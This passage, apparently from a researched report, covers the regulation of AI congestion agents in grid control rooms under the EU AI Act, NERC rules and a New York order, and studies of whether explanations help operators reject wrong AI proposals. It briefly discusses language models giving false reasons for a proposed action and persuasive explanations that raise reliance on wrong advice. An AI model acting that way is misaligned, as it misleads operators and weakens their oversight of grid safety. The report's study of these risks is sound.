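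The Act also exempts systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk. McCann FitzGerald expect this to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects equipment does more than the minor supporting tasks the exemption covers. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its assessment.

### When do the duties start?

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

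Under the amended Article 111, a system already in use on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This test could be difficult to apply to a learned agent. If a TSO introduces an agent in November 2027 and retrains it every month, the code may stay the same while the policy changes a great deal. The article does not settle whether new weights count as a significant change in design.

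Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state-owned TSO would need to find out whether it counts as a public authority.

Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had to address AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems, whether those systems are high-risk or only advisory. After the Omnibus, they must take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A TSO with an AI assistant in its control room therefore already has to help operators learn about the tool, even if the Act never requires it to log the tool's proposals.

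### Logs and how long to keep them

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system's operation, and track its performance after release.

Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article sets no such list for grid agents, so it does not expressly require their logs to include the rejected options, the explanation on the screen or the operator's reason for an override.

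*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this kind of logging is inadequate when people and AI work together. Ordinary logs contain inputs, outputs, software versions and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles or from how people exercise oversight. In the invented case, such a log could show that the agent proposed a busbar split and that the grid received a redispatch order, but not that a crew was working on the coupler.

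Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. A supplier that hosts the agent may control some of the logs, so the TSO's contract should guarantee access to them.

Six months is a short time to keep records that a grid investigation may need. The TSO could delete the record of a 6 October 2026 decision on 6 April 2027, before anyone connected it with a similar event in autumn 2027. Saving storage is a weak reason to delete it so soon, because grid snapshots take up only about 17 GB a year.

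### Information, oversight and the stop button

Article 13 covers what the provider tells the TSO. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", as reproduced in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could meet much of this with a good manual, and Article 13 does not require a written reason for each proposed action.

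The European Commission's *Article 14* is more relevant to the operator. It lists five things that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples below apply them to a congestion agent.

| What the person must be able to do | Possible application in a control room |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | See which limits the agent did not check and which data it lacked |
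| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Practise with wrong proposals that look convincing |
| Interpret its output correctly | See that "80%" describes past results and not the forecast |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject a busbar split, or undo it after a new N-1 check |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Block further commands and finish or reverse a half-completed redispatch |

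A "safe state" is hard to define on a power grid, because software can stop cleanly partway through a busbar split or a redispatch and still leave the grid insecure or out of balance. The TSO would have to define safe stopping points for the grid as well as the software, possibly separately for each action.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Under one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits they cannot override. A safety shield could provide such a limit if the agent could not switch it off. Under the same recital, overseers should have the competence, training and authority to do their job. Authority matters in a control room because an operator who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent may get it too late.

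Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers who use a high-risk system in the workplace must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. Operators can then ask who will see records of their reaction times and overrides, although Article 26 does not require deployers to reach an agreement with them.

The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, expressly excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. For other high-risk systems in that annex, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision that relied on the system and significantly affects them. A household that loses power after an agent's mistake cannot use Article 86 to demand an explanation. The right would not normally protect the operator either, so the operator has to rely on the duties in Articles 13 and 14.

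### What are the rules in North America?

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, surveys and interviews found that companies were already using AI in real-time operations, so the paper offers questions to ask about a tool and does not argue for or against its use.

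Most of NERC's advice on AI concerns the people who work with it. NERC blames many early failures of new technology on too little attention to how people interact with the system. It wants operators to be able to question an AI tool's answers, and it warns against designs that treat "humans as hazards" to be removed. An AI assistant can free up an operator's attention, but that benefit disappears if the tool adds distractions and makes the operator switch tasks more often.

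CIGRE provides voluntary advice internationally. Its technical brochure *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* comes from a working group led by Marot, with Bessa as secretary. The group surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. It examined five uses in detail, including congestion management, which it chose for their maturity and the industry's interest in them. The group also warns that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations. The survey predates most of the tools now in testing, so its adoption figures are a poor guide to current practice.

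The binding rules are NERC's reliability standards. In the United States they become mandatory once FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. Three are particularly relevant:

- TOP-001 requires the company that runs a transmission area to keep it reliable by acting itself or instructing others to act. The company must also let its operators approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment.
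- PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate.
- PER-005 requires companies to train operators for their reliability tasks and check their abilities again when those tasks change.

These standards don't prohibit automatic action, and North American grids already use automatic balancing and special protection schemes. But software cannot hold an operator's certificate, so a company that lets an agent switch lines still needs a certified person at the desk. The company also remains responsible for the grid's reliability. A new agent may change the operator's tasks enough to require more training.

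Each reliability standard sets its own rules for keeping evidence of compliance. Recent versions of TOP-001 require companies to keep operator logs and voice recordings for at least 90 days. This evidence has to show that the company met the standard, so if an agent proposes a busbar split and the operator rejects it, the company could comply without keeping the proposal, the alternatives or the explanation.

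Separately, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to submit an inventory of every way they use AI. They have 60 days, which means until 16 November, counting from the date of the order. Utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will assess against common frameworks for AI governance, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

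The commission's concerns include invented answers, poor transparency and "functional brittleness". Its definition of AI includes systems that make predictions or recommendations, so a congestion tool that only advises operators belongs in the inventory, even though the EU might not treat it as high-risk. The inventories may still miss some important control-room software, because the order is addressed to utilities, while an independent body, NYISO, runs the state's high-voltage grid.

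### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | Who must log or report | What | For how long | Who must be able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers build in logging; providers and deployers keep the logs they control | Events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring | At least six months | The people the deployer assigns to oversight |
| EU AI Act, advisory tools that are not high-risk | Nobody under Article 12 | Nothing under Article 12 | No minimum | No one under Article 14 |
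| NERC reliability standards | The company that runs the grid | Evidence that it met each standard | Varies; 90 days for operator logs in TOP-001 | Certified operators |
| NERC white paper and CIGRE brochure | Nobody; both are voluntary | Advice only | No minimum | They recommend human involvement |
| New York order | Utilities | An inventory of AI uses, and the policies for them | Due within 60 days | The order is an inquiry, not an operating rule |

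### What do the rules leave open?

None of these regimes sets a standard for the quality of an explanation. They don't require a minimum level of faithfulness, a test for it, or a display of the alternatives. Under Article 14, operators must be able to interpret the output correctly, but a clear load-flow display might achieve that without showing why the agent chose the action.

If a language model reports the right figures for option A but gives a false reason for choosing it, a regulator could argue that the explanation prevents the operator from interpreting the output correctly. But the regulator would have no threshold or prescribed test to apply, and the provider could reply that the operator understood the consequences of the action.

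The rules also set no minimum length for a veto window and no limit on how many requests an agent may send at once, so an operator could have the legal power to override an agent but too little time to use it. None of the regimes requires a TSO to store explanations as displayed, be able to replay decisions exactly, or measure how often operators catch wrong proposals.

A TSO can fill some of these gaps when it buys or commissions an agent. McCann FitzGerald note that, under the draft guidelines, a critical entity may require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents without disclosing its designation as critical. These documents could also require a log of every candidate action, a successful replay of past decisions, and a test in which operators try to find wrong proposals with and without the agent's explanations. The test would be the most demanding requirement because the supplier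 would have to show that its explanations improve decisions.

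## Have explanations been shown to help grid operators?

No published study appears to have tested whether explanations help grid operators accept an agent's correct proposals and reject its wrong ones. Researchers have watched one engineer and eight operators use AI advice on grid problems, and have asked other operators about attitudes to automation. None of these studies compared the same advice with and without an explanation, so they cannot show whether explanations improve decisions.

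### What would a test need?

A test of whether explanations help operators has to give both groups the same advice. If one group gets an agent's proposals with reasons and the other gets no agent, any difference between them could come from the proposals rather than the reasons. For the invented 400 MW line, both groups could see the proposal to split the busbar and the loadings of 93% and 97%, while only one group sees which inputs led the agent to choose the split. A TSO could instead treat the loadings as the explanation and hide them from one group, but it would then have to record how long those operators spent recalculating them with their own software.

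A test of whether explanations help operators has to include some wrong advice. If every proposal is right, an operator who accepts everything gets a perfect score, and an explanation that encourages blind acceptance looks like a success. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant judged an AI system's answers to eight problems. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, which gave them a reason to look for errors.

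The test should include several kinds of error, because using only errors that the explanation can reveal would overstate the explanation's value. For example, an explanation that lists missing data could warn an operator that the agent has no access to work permits, but a chart of SHAP values could not, because it covers only the inputs the agent has.

A study's main result should be the quality of the operator's final decision, which is hard to grade because several remedies may work. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, gave each solution two penalty scores. The system penalty adds up how far equipment remains outside its limits. The action penalty measures how much the operator changed, such as the number of switching operations and the amount of generation moved. With scores like these, an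 operator who rejects a wrong proposal and then does something worse gets no credit for the rejection.

### One engineer, with and without advice

Wenskovitch and colleagues at PNNL used these scores in an early trial of ACAT, the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool. ACAT recommends actions when the loss of a grid element would break a limit. The tool was a prototype at level 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, trained on a single grid with a fixed layout.

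One person took part, partly because of pandemic restrictions. He was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience in real-time control room operation. After a training session, he worked on a simulated 118-bus grid in PNNL's replica of a control room. He solved each scenario with and without ACAT, on different days, and had a load-flow program and an operations manual each time.

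*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper on the trial, refers to six scenarios, while the full paper lists seven. The table compares the operator's first attempt without ACAT with his attempt using it.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Action penalty without | Action penalty with |
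|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north | Easy | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage in the west | Easy | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Overloads after a line loss in the west | Easy | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Overload after a transformer loss in the south | Medium | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after a line loss | Medium | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse after a transformer loss | Medium | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
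| Possible blackout | Hard | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

Neither the time he took nor the average number of actions differed significantly between the two conditions. The zero in the table is for a scenario that he solved from memory. Including that scenario, he averaged 485 seconds without ACAT and 467 with it. Excluding the scenario, he averaged 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it. Which condition looks faster therefore depends on a single trial.

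Practice also makes the action penalties hard to interpret. In the southern overload, the penalty fell from 369 to 182 with ACAT, and Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that the tool had objectively helped. But the participant had already solved that scenario without ACAT, and when he repeated it without the tool, the penalty was 285. The western overloads are better evidence for ACAT, because he solved them with the tool first and still had a lower penalty than on the next day without it. In the western high-voltage case, the penalty was higher with ACAT (296, compared with 77 without it), probably because he chose a different solution. He also scored 296 in a repeat without the tool.

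In the scenario with voltage collapse after a transformer loss, he tested a solution in the study program that removed every violation. He then skipped the step of switching a reactor because he was confident fewer actions would be enough. The solution he carried out left a system penalty of 79. The comparison happened to reveal this mistake, which a trust survey would not have shown.

Heart-rate variability, which tends to fall as mental effort rises, suggested a slightly higher load with ACAT. The engineer's own ratings were, on average, very similar with and without it. In the southern overload, the heart-rate data suggested more effort without ACAT, but his ratings suggested more effort with it.

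His trust in ACAT was low. In five of the seven scenarios he rated it between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the operating procedures. His lowest rating for understanding, an average of 1.86, was for the statement "I understand how ACAT will assist me with decisions I have to make." He also felt he had not used ACAT enough to judge its reliability.

Some of his distrust may have been justified. ACAT often recommended load shedding, which operators treat as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without it. The tool did not recommend switching lines or starting idle power plants, which are common remedies. Wenskovitch and colleagues did not grade each recommendation as right or wrong, so their data cannot show which rejections were sensible.

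ACAT also identified equipment by bus number, while operators normally use substation names. The engineer reported that interpreting ACAT's results took longer than carrying out a solution without it. Developers can fix the naming with a lookup table, which would probably help an operator more than explaining how the neural network works. Wenskovitch and colleagues likewise suggest that more transparency may not be enough to build trust if the recommendations don't improve.

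The trial tested advice rather than explanations, because ACAT listed actions in both the good and bad cases and no version added reasons. The trial had one participant, so even a large difference would be weak evidence about other operators.

### Eight operators and GridOptions

The GridOptions tool is a better test case because operators use it in a live control room and it shows evidence about each switching plan. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight of its users at TenneT, who were senior operators. All eight answered questions about trust and worked through a series of tasks, but the study measured workload and usability for only three.

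| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 | Completing 11 steps in the interface, with or without help |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | Agreement with ten statements about the tool |
| Workload | 0 | 3 | The operator's own rating of effort and strain; lower is better |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Confidence in AI tools and willingness to use them |

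To calculate the task score, the researchers gave each operator a prescribed series of steps and noted whether the operator completed each one alone, completed it with help, or failed. Nobody failed a step. Four operators made no mistakes, two asked about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The score of 90 therefore shows that operators could find their way around the tool, but it doesn't measure how well their chosen plans would have protected the grid.

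The researchers hand-picked the three operators in the usability and workload sessions. They chose two who had done very well on the tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results, and added one who had done less well. A workload of zero from three people in a calm session is also a poor guide to workload on a night with several faults. Viebahn and colleagues note that stress could change the results.

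They also recorded how the three operators worked when left to themselves. The usual sequence had 20 steps. An operator looked at the default plan for the day, found the congested hours, checked which equipment was overloaded, opened the alternatives, identified the best one, and examined the switching it needed. The designers had expected this sequence. The operators differed only in sometimes skipping the substation drawing, because they already knew the switching.

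Following the expected sequence closely is good when the tool is right. If the tool made a mistake, an operator would do better to leave the sequence, for example to run a separate load flow. The evaluation included no cases in which the tool offered a poor solution, and Viebahn and colleagues propose such cases for further tests. It also didn't compare GridOptions with an alternative, such as the old way of working or a version that listed the plans without their loadings.

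Researchers could fairly easily add a measure of decision quality to this design. When the operator identifies the best plan, they could record the choice and calculate how that plan performs after each possible single failure. They could then repeat the sessions with an error planted in one plan's figures. The study met its aim of providing a baseline for the interface, and most of the preparation for a proper test is already done.

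### Attitudes in the Nordic countries

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. Their answers indicated that a more volatile grid requires more active balancing work, and that operators see automation as essential. The operators also raised concerns about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Experience with outdated systems and too many tools had made them more hesitant.

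These answers help a TSO decide how to introduce an agent. An operator who already has too many screens may resent an explanation that needs another one. But the survey measured only attitudes, and an operator who thinks automation is essential might still be bad at noticing when it is wrong. With 15 people, the survey is also too small to give precise figures for those attitudes.

### Why trust and usability do not measure correct overrides

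GridOptions' trust score of 69.2 could be too high or too low, depending on how reliable the tool is. To judge the score, researchers would have to know that reliability and whether operators trust the tool less in the cases where it is wrong. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, whose framework covers GridOptions, write that work on measuring its reliability and uncertainty is still needed for adequate trust.

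Explanations can also make people more accepting of a less accurate AI, as *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found when participants could interpret the system's reasoning or challenge it. The study presents this kind of interaction as a way to match trust to the system's actual competence, but greater acceptance could equally mean that people accepted more of the system's mistakes. The study relied on participants' own reports of trust, which cannot distinguish the two.

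Researchers can measure reliance directly by recording a person's choice before and after the advice appears. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which is about protecting drones from cyberattacks, does this and reports trust separately. It uses two rates:

relative positive AI reliance = switches from a wrong first choice to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first choice and right advice

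relative positive self-reliance = right first choices kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first choice and wrong advice

Suppose grid operators work through 40 cases in which they disagree with an agent, and that the agent is right in half of them. These invented results show what an explanation could do:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
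| Kept the right choice against wrong advice, out of 20 | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) |
| Followed the advice, out of 40 | 16 | 28 |
| Right final decisions, out of 40 | 24 | 24 |

The explanation makes operators follow the agent much more often, and they would probably report more trust, but they make no more right decisions. If the agent were right in nine out of ten disagreements, the same two rates would raise the share of right decisions from 52% to 76%. The TSO would still have to weigh this gain against the wrong actions that operators no longer stop, so it needs the two rates separately.

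Asking operators for a first choice makes them think before they see the advice, which they may not do in ordinary work, so some cases should show the advice immediately. Researchers can then count how often operators accept wrong proposals and reject right ones, as *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) did in its study of a tracking system.

Usability also differs from decision quality. An interface that lets an operator confirm a plan in one click is easy to use even when the plan is wrong. A warning that makes the operator check a second screen may lower the usability score but prevent an overload.

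Operator satisfaction is an especially poor measure under the N-1 rule because the failures a plan must withstand rarely happen. An operator who accepts a bad plan or rejects a good one will usually finish the shift without incident. Unless someone later recalculates the effects of those failures and tells the operator the result, the operator may work for months and report high satisfaction without discovering either mistake.

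### What AI4REALNET and PNNL have done since

AI4REALNET has prepared for larger trials with people. According to CORDIS, by September 2025 the project had defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios across its three fields. It had also written procedures for measuring workload, trust and user experience through InteractiveAI, the screen where operators see the agent's suggestions. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns.

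Results from grid operators are scarce so far. Among the publications listed on CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the GridOptions evaluation appears to be the only study that measured grid operators using a tool. The project runs until March 2027 and could test two features that Bessa lists among the project's software, an explainability dashboard and a function for predicting the agent's failures. The trials would have to include wrong suggestions and count how many of them the operators reject with and without the dashboard, because measuring only workload, trust and user experience would not show that either feature works.

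Wenskovitch and colleagues planned a larger study of ACAT with several engineers. More recent work at PNNL has focused on training. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026), a presentation about the laboratory's simulated control room, describes simulator exercises in which a trainer asked operators from four utilities what had changed on the grid, what it meant and what would happen next. The trainer rated their answers from 1 to 5. A newer course teaches critical thinking, including how to identify the assumptions behind a conclusion.

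Neither course tests AI explanations, but the team has developed a measure that such a test could use. It plans to log which displays an operator opens after an event and compare them with the best sequence:

content accuracy = displays in both sequences ÷ (displays in both + extra displays + missing displays)

If the best sequence has five displays and the operator opens four of them, misses one and opens one that is not needed, the score is 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. A separate score measures whether the operator opened them in the right order. In a test of explanations, logs of the displays opened could show whether operators who receive a reason still look at the load flow or go straight to the confirm button. The logs would help explain a good or bad result, although an operator can open every correct display and still make the wrong decision.

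### Could a TSO run the test?

The small number of users makes it hard to test whether explanations help. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition* calculated that it needed 276 participants for its four conditions, and TenneT has eight GridOptions users. A TSO can partly make up for this by having each operator judge many proposals, some with explanations and some without.

Earlier examples used an operator who rejects 60% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones. Suppose an explanation improves these rates to 80% and 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of proposals needed in each condition is roughly:

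n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The test would need 7.8 × (0.24 + 0.16) ÷ 0.04 = 78 wrong proposals and 7.8 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0025 = 429 right proposals per condition. Divided among eight operators, that is about 10 wrong and 54 right proposals each per condition, or 128 proposals per operator across both conditions. At five minutes per proposal, the test would take each operator almost 11 hours.

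This is a minimum because the formula treats all decisions as independent, while decisions by the same operator tend to be similar. If one of the eight operators accepts nearly every proposal, that habit affects an eighth of the data. Several TSOs would have to take part before anyone could generalise about grid operators. About 16% of the proposals would be wrong, which is probably more than in real work and may make operators more alert than usual.

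The ACAT trial shows why operators should not see the same case both with and without an explanation, since they may remember the solution. Researchers can instead prepare pairs of similarly difficult cases, then give half of the operators the explanation for one case in each pair and the other half the explanation for the other case. All operators first need enough practice to know roughly how reliable the agent is. The ACAT participant lacked this practice.

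Researchers can make such comparisons in a simulated control room. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 participants in a simulated chemical plant into four groups with different levels of support, including an AI system. For an agent that acts by itself, researchers could also measure how quickly operators take over, as *Shadow operator* (2023) did with two operators of an air-separation process. Neither took over until at least 114 seconds after the software began making wrong decisions.

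Operators already have to train, so finding 11 hours of an operator's time may be easier than it sounds. PNNL's critical-thinking course takes 12 hours, and the laboratory offers credit towards NERC certification to encourage utilities to take part. A TSO could build the test into a similar course, so that operators practise finding an agent's mistakes while researchers measure whether its explanations help.

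## What do experiments with other operators and decision makers show?

In other fields, adding an explanation to AI advice makes people's decisions only slightly more accurate on average, if at all. It often makes them follow the advice more, including when the advice is wrong. The studies closest to grid operation involved air traffic controllers and operators from a power plant, mines and pulp mills. None of these studies measured whether explanations improved decisions.

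### Power plants, mines and pulp mills

EXPLAIN, an EU-funded project on explainable AI in industry, built a dashboard for operators of the Boxberg power plant in Germany, owned by the energy company LEAG. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues) describes how it works. A neural network learns to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation. When the plant behaves unusually, the network reproduces the readings poorly, and the software turns the size of the error into an anomaly score.

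The dashboard explains each anomaly in five ways:

- similar anomalies from the past, whose causes the staff may already know;
- a chart of how much each sensor contributed to the score;
- a sensor's actual readings next to the network's version, which approximates normal behaviour;
- the alarms that occurred at the same time;
- a short text summary.

In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each and asked them to rate parts of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). The operators rated the sensor chart highest because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to look for the fault. The researchers added the text summary after the interviews, so nobody rated it.

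The explanations were meant to help operators tell real anomalies from false alarms. The researchers didn't compare how well operators did this with and without the explanations, so the ratings show only what operators expected to find useful. The operators also worried about "chronic dissenters", colleagues who would object to every anomaly and so teach the software to stop showing real ones. A TSO that retrains an agent on overrides runs the same risk.

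*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), another EXPLAIN study, tested explanations with 14 control-room operators, eight from mining and six from pulp production. A neural network predicted an important process value, and a dashboard showed which sensors had influenced the prediction. The researchers covered the prediction with paper and asked the operators to work it out from the explanations.

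Only two of seven operators in the pulp process and two of six in the mining process used the explanations to make their predictions. (These group sizes don't match the participant numbers given elsewhere in the paper.) The others looked at the sensors they normally watch and predicted what the process would do. The paper doesn't report how accurate the predictions were, and no group worked without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations improved predictions. The four who used the explanations had understood them better beforehand than the others had. In the mining case, the dashboard also lacked sensors that operators normally rely on.

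A similar test for a grid agent would hide the proposed action, show the explanation and ask the operator what the agent chose. An operator might correctly answer "split the busbar" just because they would have done the same. Brorsson and colleagues recommend including forecasts that turned out to be wrong, which makes such matches less likely.

### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested explanations with 11 experts (mostly instructors) and 10 students near the end of their training. The task was to keep aircraft from flying too close together. An algorithm generated many possible route changes, improved the better ones over many rounds, and proposed a solution.

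One display showed only the proposed routes and the instructions to give the pilots. The other added a heat map of the routes the algorithm had explored, with green areas where aircraft would stay more than seven nautical miles apart and red areas where they would not. A controller could use it to see why an aircraft should turn right rather than left. The heat map is therefore more like the comparison table for the 400 MW line than a chart of SHAP values.

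Each participant used both displays in a simulator, completing one practice scenario and one scored scenario with each display. The researchers estimated mental workload from brain activity measured with electrodes on the scalp.

| Measure | Result with the heat map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool, from a questionnaire | Higher | 0.048 |
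| Acceptance, from brain activity | No significant difference | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on work performance, from a questionnaire | No significant difference | 0.620 |

The type of display accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in measured workload, and most of the variation came from differences between people. With 21 participants and p-values this close to the usual limit of 0.05, another group could easily give different results.

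Cartocci and colleagues suggest that heat maps could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions, but acknowledge that they didn't measure speed, accuracy or errors. The lower workload could mean that the heat map made the proposal easier to check, or that it reassured controllers so that they checked less.

In interviews, the experts preferred the plain display and warned that heat maps could cover important information. The controllers considered the heat maps more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. Some of them, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the AI proposed something different. The study didn't record whether the AI was right in those cases, so it doesn't show whether the doubt was helpful or dangerous.

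### Does an explanation add anything to the advice?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between answers, such as whether a prediction was right. The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread between people.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect on performance (g) |
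|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, compared with no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76) |
| Advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | Part of the 7,706 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | Part of the 7,706 | 0.28 (significant) |

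If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would be about five points, and 0.09 would be less than one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice rather than the explanations. The less reliable studies reported larger benefits from explanations, so the true effect of explanations may be smaller than 0.09.

Haag found no significant difference between explanations based on feature attribution, counterfactuals and examples, so a TSO can't assume that replacing SHAP charts with counterfactuals will improve decisions. The choice may still matter for a grid, because the result is an average across many different tasks.

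A newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't establish that the explanations caused the larger gain. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, such as having better AI or easier tasks.

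They also found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Their 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found the same pattern (g = −0.23). If this held for congestion, a TSO with a very good agent would lose some accuracy by having operators review its proposals. It might still want the review, because average accuracy doesn't reflect how much harm a rare serious mistake could do.

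A small experiment shows that an explanation can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on accuracy.

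Another experiment used explanations from a reinforcement-learning policy, the kind of controller many grid agents use. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that people given spoken explanations improved 2.4 times as fast as people given none, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.151). All groups reached about the same peak performance. If the faster learning is real, explanations might be most useful while operators are getting to know an agent.

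### Do explanations make wrong advice more convincing?

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied how 240 people used AI advice when judging the prices of second-hand cars. The AI combined an assessment of each car's photographs with one of its specifications, and the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also received a plain-language explanation.

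Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. The odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.20. Explanations may therefore have made these overrides slightly rarer or slightly more common, but there was no sign of the large increase a TSO would hope for. Explanations made people follow the advice more, by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong.

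Even so, participants with explanations made more accurate decisions, which is possible because most of the advice was right. Suppose there are two possible answers, a share p of the advice is right, and an explanation makes people follow all advice d percentage points more often. Accuracy then changes by:

change in accuracy = d × (2p − 1)

If d is 4 points and the advice is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by 2 points. If the advice is right only half the time, accuracy doesn't change. An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy without helping anyone recognise a mistake.

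Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Participants followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. Disagreement didn't change their decisions. If a control room display showed that two programs approved a busbar split, an operator might similarly take their agreement as proof, even though it would be weak evidence if both had used the same outdated measurement.

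The style of an explanation can also matter. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made participants rely more on the AI but did not meaningfully improve their average accuracy. Fewer participants were more accurate than the AI when the explanations were persuasive. A TSO that uses a language model should therefore instruct it to state facts an operator can check, not to argue for the agent's choice.

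### Explanations that make checking easier

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these experiments used explanations that people could not check. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than the presence of an explanation did. If that finding holds, researchers should ask how much an explanation reduces the work of finding errors.

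For the 400 MW line, the explanation "line loading contributed 0.45 to the score" gives the operator almost nothing to check. "The line goes to 93% if its neighbour fails" is better because the operator can repeat the calculation. "This assumes that the plant produces 0 MW, but the latest measurement is 70 MW" is better still because it shows where the proposal may be wrong without any calculation.

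Explanations commonly make people accept AI advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong, but some experiments show this is not inevitable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier work in which explanations of cause and effect helped people notice when an AI system was wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. They also cite one in which feature-importance explanations led people to follow more correct advice without making them worse at rejecting wrong advice.

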